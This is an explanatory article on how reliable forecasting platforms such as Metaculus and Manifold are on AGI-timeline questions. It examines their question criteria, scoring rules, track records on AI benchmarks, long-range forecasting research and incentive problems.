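# How reliable are Metaculus, Manifold and other forecasting platforms on long-range AI questions?

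## How the platforms work and what their AGI questions ask

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect predictions about future events and record who was right. Two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, run questions on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI has no agreed definition, but loosely it means an AI system as capable as a person at all kinds of mental work. Journalists quote the platforms' dates, and Metaculus says in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its AGI question is among its most cited.

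Defenders of these forecasts say that a crowd whose past predictions have been scored is more reliable than the alternatives, mostly pundits and company executives. Critics answer that the questions describe something narrower than AGI, that distant questions give forecasters little incentive to be accurate, and that the predicted dates swing with the news.

### From many forecasts to one date

Metaculus forecasters compete for leaderboard places, medals and, in tournaments, cash prizes, without staking any money. On a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates, using sliders to combine up to five humps of different widths and weights. Metaculus pools these curves into one and calls its median the community prediction. The median is the date with half the pooled probability on either side, and it is the single date that newspapers print. The site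 also shows a middle-50% range, with a quarter of the crowd's probability before it and a quarter after it.

The formula that Metaculus has used gives recent forecasts much more weight. It orders the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. On a question with 1,900 standing forecasts, the latest 200 carry about nine-tenths of the weight. This keeps the date current, but it makes the large number of forecasters shown next to the date a poor guide to how many people are setting it.

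Manifold users trade shares in outcomes using mana, a play currency that can't be turned into cash. Each new user gets 1,000 mana. A share pays one mana if its outcome happens, so a Yes share priced at 0.60 implies a probability of 60%. A trader who thinks the true chance is higher buys, which pushes the price up. Orders go first to any standing offers from other users and then to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. According to Prediction Markets World, a guide to betting sites, the program holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool has 100 of each, the price is 50%, and someone who spends 50 mana on Yes receives about 83 shares and moves the price to 69%. With 1,000 of each, the same bet moves it only to 52%. Many of Manifold's AGI markets have a couple of dozen traders or fewer, so one enthusiast can have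 a large effect on the price.

Whoever creates a Manifold market also settles it, on their own judgement, and moderators overrule them only in exceptional cases.

Kalshi and Polymarket sell similar shares for real money. Kalshi matches the bids and offers that traders post, rather than using an automated pool of this sort. *Prediction Market FAQ*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the argument for real stakes. If a market were consistently worse than the best expert, anyone could get rich by betting on whatever the expert says, and those bets would move the price to the expert's estimate. Manifold replies that its traders compete for prestige, and that play-money markets have forecast well in sports and inside companies such as Google. The argument for real stakes also assumes that traders will wait for their winnings, which many may not want to do on a question about the 2030s.

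### Scoring

A platform where forecasters don't bet needs another way to reward honest forecasts. Such platforms usually use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to score best when they state the probability they believe.

The Brier score, the easiest scoring rule to follow, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 80% and reports it expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 0.9 or 0.7 instead raises the expected score to 0.17, so honest forecasts do better, though only slightly. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, which *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* uses as a baseline.

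Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gives 99% to the wrong answer scores −4.6, and one who gives it 99.9% scores −6.9. On date questions, the score depends on how high the forecaster's probability curve is at the date when the event occurred. Questions can be scored only after they resolve, and neither of the two main AGI questions had resolved by late July 2026, so the track record that defenders cite comes from other questions.

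### The strong question

The strong question is Metaculus question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). It requires a single system that can pass four tests, each of which at least some humans can pass. Manifold's mirror market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces the rules at length.

The first test is a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. Participants can send text, images and audio files. The test has to be adversarial, meaning that the judges are told to ask difficult questions and do their best to unmask the computer. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think it was well designed.

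The second requirement is physical. Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent. Again, one demonstration is enough.

The system must also average at least 90% on MMLU, a question-and-answer test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects, published by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks from Hendrycks, Steven Basart and others, with only one attempt at each problem.

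The question also requires that a single unified system do all of this, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on the exam or name the car parts as it works. This is meant to exclude a set of specialist programs combined just for these tests.

The question is settled by whichever of three things happens first: someone demonstrates a system that passes every test, the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system would pass, or a committee rules by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks. A company with a commercial reason to announce AGI could make such a statement without running a single test. Metaculus administrators would presumably then decide whether to believe the company, since only they can formally settle a question. For some of its most important questions, Metaculus has a named council decide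 instead.

The question's text changed while people were forecasting on it. The version on Manifold requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test, as well as a 90% average. The copy that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* stored on 26 February 2026 no longer has the 75% minimum. Its link for the Ferrari model goes to a web page archived on 9 January 2025, so somebody edited the criteria after that day, but the link doesn't show when the minimum was removed.

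It is less clear whether the closing date also moved. In February 2025 the question was due to close on 24 December 2199, and the crowd put 1.7% of its probability after that date. A year later, the timeline on the question page ended in 2079, which may reflect a new closing date or only a change in the display.

Metaculus acknowledges that edits to an open question can hurt forecasters' scores if they change its meaning, and its administrators weigh fairness before making one. Edits also make forecasts harder to compare over time. Dropping the floor makes the question easier, so part of any later move towards an earlier date could come from the edit rather than from forecasters changing their minds about AI. That part is probably small, since the exam marks look easier to achieve than the robot or the Turing test. Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026 the median moved about seven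 months later, which an easier question can't explain. A shorter timeline would not by itself shift the median if forecasters could still put probability beyond its end, but they couldn't say how that late probability was spread.

### The weak question

Metaculus question 3479 is a few months older. A user called Anthony posted it in January 2020 as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), with four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. Here too a single unified system has to pass them all:

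- A Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. (If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?)
- A score at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
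- The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The system must learn it from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours' worth of play.

Three of these conditions have already been met, according to Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports that his post credits GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which leaves only the Atari game. This count is generous because it combines results from three OpenAI models when the question requires a single system, although later models can presumably do what the earlier ones did. The SAT condition is harder to accept as met, because labs seldom disclose their training data and outsiders cannot count the exams in it.

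The Turing test is also open to argument. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) ranks it as the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one that involves an opponent. A judge can easily identify a commercial chatbot, however well it talks, by asking for something its maker's rules forbid, since the chatbot will refuse.

Related questions have not had clear outcomes. Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which had five forecasters, as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. It uses that ruling when nobody can establish what happened, and no forecaster receives a score. The ruling may have had more to do with the contest, which had stopped running, than with Turing tests. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters and closed with a crowd forecast of 60%. It was still unresolved in December 2024.

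### The current dates

In a copy of the Metaculus listing stored between 26 July and 26 October 2026, the strong question had a median of 8 November 2030 and a middle-50% range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. The weak question had a median of 3 September 2027 and a middle-50% range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

The early end of the forecast range for the weak question has now passed, but forecasters who put probability there may have had a good reason. The strong question resolves to the date when the developers first publicly described the winning system, even if the verdict comes much later. If the weak question works the same way, some forecasters may think that a qualifying system already exists but nobody has checked it.

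An undated copy of Manifold's mirror of the strong question, which had 23 traders, gave an "expected" year of 2036. That figure is a mean, which a long tail of late dates pulls later than the median, so comparing it with Metaculus's median date exaggerates any disagreement between the two crowds.

### What the dates measure

Some critics say the criteria are too weak. A system might pass every test and still be unable to hold down a job, because the tests are short and self-contained, and none involves learning a new role or running a project for weeks. A survey of AGI forecasts on the forum LessWrong, which Longterm Wiki summarises, includes a warning that a system that passes the benchmarks may not be agentic enough to replace human workers. On Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, but the market had seven traders and its creator will settle it by asking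 whether the winning system feels like AGI, so it amounts to an informal poll.

The questions could also stay open after very capable systems exist. A system that automated all office work but couldn't use a screwdriver would not satisfy the strong question. The weak question could stay open for years, even with a system far better than any person at mathematics, if no lab wants to spend a week on an old Atari game.

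A separate Metaculus question, on how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, has a median answer of 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can build the model Ferrari. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Still, it is hard to read the strong AGI date as the crowd's view of when AI will catch up with people, because forecasts on the same site imply that AI will have overtaken them by then.

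Some forecasters read the criteria closely, but others probably forecast whatever AGI means to them. If so, the median combines answers to different questions. Metaculus encourages this when its own publicity describes the question simply as one about when AGI will arrive.

The defence of exact criteria is that nobody can score forecasts without them. Metaculus compares resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question is settled, to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and everybody else will learn very little from the forecasts. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" A question about the country's score in a named index for a named year is narrower, but it has an answer. Metaculus also concedes that good questions are harder to write when they concern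 the more distant future.

Some Manifold questions are worded more loosely. *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human" by the end of 2025?* was to be resolved by a poll of users, and commenters were soon arguing over whether a system that answers questions well but can't do a desk job counts as smart. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required the agreement of "industry experts", and one user declined to bet because they considered such experts biased. The looser wording left the meaning of AGI to be settled at resolution, when people have positions to protect. The defenders are right that a flawed test everyone can read is a better basis for forecasting than an undefined term.

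Better tests than these may exist. Hendrycks, two of whose benchmarks are used in the strong question, has since worked with a large group on *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It averages scores from ten equally weighted categories of mental ability and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* asks when a released system will score above 95%. In December 2025 it gave a 44% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2032, which puts the halfway point at about 2031. The forecast on Metaculus's strong question, which includes a robotics test, was 2033 that winter. Critics of the robotics test would expect the Metaculus date to be later, but the Manifold question had only eleven traders, so the difference is weak evidence at most.

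## How forecasts about AI have turned out, and how far ahead they reach

One argument for trusting a forecasting crowd is that independent errors mostly cancel out in the median. If a hundred people estimate a date, some will guess too early and others too late. An error that everyone shares doesn't cancel, however many people take part. Defenders of the platforms add that public scores let anyone check how large the remaining errors have been.

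### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), Metaculus staff scored every resolved question in the site's AI categories. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better), against 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. A forecaster who was 70% confident in every answer, and right 70% of the time, would score 0.21. Critics had called the site's AI forecasts "near chance". Metaculus replied that some questions are close to coin flips, and that even if the crowd's probabilities had been exactly right, it would have scored worse than 0.207 on this set nearly a quarter of the time.

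The reply is fair, but the 50% baseline is easy to beat. If three in ten questions of this kind resolve Yes, someone who answers 30% to all of them also scores 0.21 without knowing anything about AI.

The crowd did better on 88 questions whose answer was a number or a date. For every possible cut-off, Metaculus computed a Brier score from the probability the forecast gave to an answer below it, then averaged the scores. The community prediction averaged 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.172 for a flat forecast that treats every answer in the range as equally likely. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

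A tournament with prize money went less well. In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed the forecasts using a log score, where higher is better, a flat forecast gets zero, and each doubling of the probability density at the true answer adds the same amount. The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat one. The questions may have been unusually hard, or the tournament may have attracted less careful work, but the scores don't show which.

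Questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts. Every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, which is probably already enough for most independent errors to cancel out.

Forecasts in the tournament were also not visibly less accurate on questions that took about two years to settle than on questions that settled within a year. This comparison covers too short a period to offer much reassurance about forecasts of AGI dates.

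### Why AGI dates are a different test

Nobody could have made a forecast in that tournament five years before it was scored. The strong question's median is about four years away, and the crowd puts half of its probability on later dates. Metaculus's own analysis also covers questions about export bans, funding for AI labs and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warns that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

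Comparing scores on short-range and long-range questions can also mislead, because people ask different things about the distant future. A question about next month might concern a close vote, while one about the next decade might concern a drastic change, for which "probably not" is usually a good forecast. Scores could therefore hold steady at longer ranges even if forecasters become worse at predicting.

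Date questions can also mislead when they are scored early, because the milestones that arrive soonest resolve first. Suppose that in 2020 a crowd gave sensible dates for a hundred AI milestones, with medians around 2030. By 2026, only the milestones that came early would have resolved. Scoring those would suggest that the crowd had underestimated the pace of progress, even if many of the others were going to arrive late. Questions that fix the date and ask for a number, such as the top score on a benchmark at the end of 2025, avoid this problem because they resolve whether progress is fast or slow. They are therefore better evidence of whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate progress.

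### How accuracy falls with distance

The best-known research on how accuracy changes as forecasts reach further ahead comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of political forecasts from experts in the 1980s and 1990s. The experts were less accurate about more distant events, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, re-examined the original figures and found a smaller drop than that phrase implies.

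A few of Tetlock's questions ran for 25 years, and the last of them ended in 2022. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts on which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. The table gives the average Brier scores for these forecasts and for two mechanical rules.

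| Topic | Horizon | Forecasters | Always "no change" | Always the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' error more than doubled between the 5-year and 25-year horizons on both topics. At 25 years they still beat both rules, including the one that relied on knowing how often change would actually happen. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared a bomb within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters. Pooling the forecasts improved accuracy most at the longest horizon,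 which counts in the platforms' favour.

These results don't transfer easily to AGI. The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and all the nuclear successes came from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects with known warning signs, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AGI has no historical base rate. Like a weapons programme, it has visible precursors, but forecasters disagree about which ones matter.

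There is also some evidence from forecasts made about a year ahead. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community and identified superforecasters, people with top records in earlier rounds. A note in the same Open Philanthropy report by Muehlhauser compares how often forecasters leaned the right way. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance, while superforecasters were well above chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but most of the project's questions lasted between one and six months.

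Muehlhauser searched for collections of older forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast said that automation would progress to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a reader could mark it right or wrong depending on whether a chess program counts. Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them no longer exist in the right form. Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, so we usually can't tell how confident they were when they were wrong. Most of the studies also lack a simple rule to compare the forecasts with, and few included a plan to check the forecasts later, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

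Metaculus fixes several of these faults, but it opened in 2015, so it can't yet have much of a record on forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

### Too slow on capabilities

A July 2021 analysis, included in Open Philanthropy's summary of earlier work, found weak signs that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In the tournament, forecasts leaned neither way on average, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

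Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, reported a much larger error in a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. In 2021 its forecasters predicted that the best system would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) gives the actual score as 50.3%, close to the 52% the forecasters had expected for 2025. On MMLU, the knowledge test that the strong question uses, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They slightly underestimated progress on video recognition, and they overestimated progress on making image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering.

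A year later the scores had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. This time Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts, in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). Metaculus ranked first, narrowly ahead of Steinhardt, and the Hypermind crowd ranked last. This is a good result for Metaculus, but it covers only two questions.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI and biosecurity. The median superforecaster gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while the median expert gave about 9%. For 2050 the figures were roughly 21% and 46%.

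When the institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more, despite their better general forecasting record. Across four AI benchmark questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

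Some later forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to score a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The median forecasts for five benchmarks turned out as follows.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
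| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The same people did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch estimates that their forecast would still have been much too low with the right one. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

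Half of the respondents thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so this group expected faster progress than most. But those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. A good record on benchmarks is not enough to decide whose AGI date to believe, because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if they disagree about how to interpret those scores.

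The error grew again in forecasts for 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, on which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the same date was also well above average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most of the panel expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue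 by December, but they passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a very low score can be close to rising quickly. Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved.

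Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would do so that year. In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields keep producing forecasts of AI progress that are too slow.

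Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is anything to explain. They have a point, because an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and writers are more likely to remember the surprises than the breakthroughs that didn't happen. The misses also aren't independent. If one new training method improves mathematics, programming and computer use in the same year, forecasts on all three will be too low, and a list of ten failures may reflect only one or two separate mistakes.

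But the fixed-date benchmark questions don't depend on anyone's memory, and forecasts on them have mostly missed in the same direction since 2021. Adding more forecasters can't remove a shared error like this. The pattern gives some reason to think that crowds' dates for new AI abilities are more often too late than too early. It doesn't show by how many years, and forecasters who have noticed it may already have adjusted their dates.

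The pattern is also weaker outside capabilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The pattern is relevant to the AGI questions on Metaculus because they are largely about capabilities.

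### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may avoid the habits of human crowds. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also found AI agents statistically level with skilled humans on its own test, ForecastBench. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete.

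These contests mostly use questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* tried two of the systems on a longer-range question, whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring about the systems' reasoning, but all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can score them until 2040. In the same post, Scott Alexander doubts that the systems' skill extends to long-term or very unusual events. When they gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, Alexander, who supports such a treaty, dismissed the answers because he considered the question outside the range of what the systems can forecast well.

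There is already some discouraging evidence about how well AI systems forecast AI progress. Alexander counts them among the forecasters who have underestimated its pace, including on the Millennium Problem. These systems learn from what people have written and look up what people are writing now, so they could easily pick up the same error from people. An AI that matches the best human forecasters on elections and interest rates may do no better than they do on AI.

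## What forecasters gain or lose on distant questions

A score or payout can give forecasters a reason to research a question that settles next month and report what they really think, though critics say platforms often reward the wrong behaviour even on these questions. Such rewards motivate forecasters much less when the answer is ten years away, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting human extinction.

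### Scores and prizes

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) divides the platforms' incentive problems into two kinds. A platform can design its rewards badly, so that people who try to score well don't produce the forecasts it needs. Or forecasters can want something other than a good score, such as a prize or a title, and report probabilities they don't believe.

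A prize for first place gives contestants a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 20 people enter a contest with one question, and all of them believe the event has a 70% chance. If everyone says 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 5% chance of winning. If one person says 80% while the rest say 70%, that person wins whenever the event happens, a 70% chance. Their expected Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.21 to 0.22, but the prize depends only on who finishes first. Even saying 60% would give them a 30% chance of winning.

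Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments to measure how much contestants gain by distorting their forecasts. In one with five questions, a contestant who knew the true probabilities faced 30 less accurate rivals. This contestant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% after distorting one forecast, and 17.3% after distorting two. The gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller once a tournament had about ten questions. But in a simulation with 100 contestants and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five only about 10% of the time, while skilled rivals whose forecasts differed slightly from the true probabilities did so about 15% of the time.

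Contestants can also lose by sharing what they know, since rivals can use it. Of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters in 2021, nine had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less than they used to, especially when there was prize money, because it was better for them not to share. The organizers of a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress eventually required at least three comments from each participant.

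A forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions too. Someone whose average is 0.16 would expect to score worse than that on any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they knew the probability exactly. Many of the most interesting questions about AGI fall in that range.

Another scoring fault affects questions that can settle early in only one way, such as whether AGI will arrive by a certain date. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question and no chance after that. If it happens, the forecasts from those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only two weeks out of 52, so an exaggerated early forecast barely worsens the score. A forecaster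 who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by saying 74%. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the problem, and that the separate platform its superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule. Metaculus already avoided the fault by giving less weight to questions that settle early.

Most of these problems do little harm to an AGI question without prizes. Forecasters have no prize to win by exaggerating, and they have less to lose by explaining their reasoning. Sempere and Lawsen also say that Metaculus users tend to cooperate and disapprove of people who pursue accuracy at others' expense. Metaculus has since replaced the points system they studied. Its tournaments now generally divide prize money in line with forecasters' scores rather than reserving it for the top few places, though medals still depend on rank.

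Forecasters can still skip a hard question or copy the crowd's answer to it. A top-50 Metaculus forecaster thought that, under the 2021 points system, someone who copied the community prediction on every question could reach the top 100 within months. Such copying is a form of herding, which means moving a forecast towards the crowd's without new evidence. It makes the community prediction slower to react to news, since people who copy rarely come back to update. Metaculus limits the harm by weighting recent forecasts heavily, so old copies soon count for little.

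### Waiting for the payout

Traders on a real-money market pay now for a share that pays out later, and they value a later payment less than an equal payment now. On distant questions, this can leave a wrong price uncorrected.

Suppose a Yes share pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, and the true probability is 60%. The trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, which would turn 61 cents into $1 over ten years. The share's expected payout of 60 cents is therefore worth about 37 cents today, and buying Yes makes sense only below that price. A No share's expected payout of 40 cents is worth about 25 cents today, so buying No makes sense only when Yes costs more than about 75 cents. When Yes costs between 37 and 75 cents, no trader gains by buying a share and holding it, even if all of them know the true probability is 60%. With one year to go, that gap would be less than 5 cents wide.

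Interest on positions narrows the gap. If the platform pays a yearly return on the stake whichever side wins, and the market price doesn't change, the same example works out as follows.

| Interest on the position | Buying Yes pays below | Buying No pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 3.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Traders on a ten-year question can sell their shares before it resolves. Someone who expects other traders to agree with them within a year can buy now and sell then, which makes a smaller mispricing worth correcting. This depends on those other traders being willing to move the price, and they face the same wait for the question to resolve.

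Discounting also pushes prices towards 50%. If a Yes share costs 20 cents and is really worth 22, the buyer makes 10%. If it is really worth 18 cents, someone betting against it pays 80 cents for a No share worth 82 and makes only 2.5%. Traders therefore have more reason to correct a low price when it is too low than when it is too high, and the reverse is true of high prices. On a set of AGI markets with different deadlines, this would overprice the unlikely early dates and underprice the likely late ones. The crowd would look less certain than it is, but the date by which it gives AGI a 50% chance would not change.

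Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, reviews the evidence and adds an experiment. Page and Clemen, who studied 1,787 markets on the betting site Intrade in 2013, found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points on distant events. The effect of the wait itself is hard to measure in real markets because traders also know less about distant events. Maresca had AI models trade on events with a known probability, and gave them the same information whether the payout was four days or two years away. The longer wait moved prices by only 0.72 points, but it cut the share of their wealth that the models put into the market from 75% to 17%. Paying interest on their positions raised that share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy.

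This is encouraging for the platforms, but two years is a short wait for an AGI question, and AI traders may be more rational than human ones.

Real platforms offer limited interest. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. It calculates interest on a position's current market value, so a trader whose shares fall from 50 cents to 25 cents earns half as much interest on them, even if their forecast later proves correct. Polymarket pays 4% on certain markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate". In March 2026, the list of eligible markets had 13 political events, none later than the 2028 US elections, and no AI questions.

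Manifold tried paying 5% interest but withdrew it because users were creating fake markets to collect the payments, and because interest was less necessary once Manifold had brought back daily loans (*New financial system*, 2026). These interest-free loans let users borrow 1–3% of the value of their positions each day. For most users, total loans can't exceed their equity (the value of their positions minus what they already owe). Loans on any one market can't exceed 5% of equity, and a market needs more than ten traders to qualify, which excludes some small AGI markets. Subscribers can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year.

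Loans do less than interest to encourage long-term bets. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* gives the example of a 100-mana bet on a fair coin that settles in a week, made by a trader who discounts future mana by 1% a day. Without loans, the bet is worth −6.8 mana to this trader. Daily loans of 1% raise that only to −6.6, while interest of 1% a day raises it to −0.07. A loan returns some of the stake early but doesn't pay the trader for waiting. The cap on total loans also discourages long-term bets, because a user who has reached it can earn faster on short-term markets. One Manifold user complained of having no mana left to invest in a three-year market with a return of more than 5%.

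Metaculus forecasters can correct a forecast at any horizon without locking up money. But research takes time, and someone who researches the strong question carefully today may wait more than a decade for a score.

When a score is delayed, an honest forecast still gives the best expected score, but a forecaster who cares a tenth as much about points in 2036 as about points now has a tenth as much reason to work on it. Honesty can stop being the best strategy when the length of the delay depends on the answer. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell, another forecasting site, about a possible antitrust suit against the big technology companies. The forecaster expected a lot of points if the answer was Yes, but thought a No would probably take five years to resolve, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

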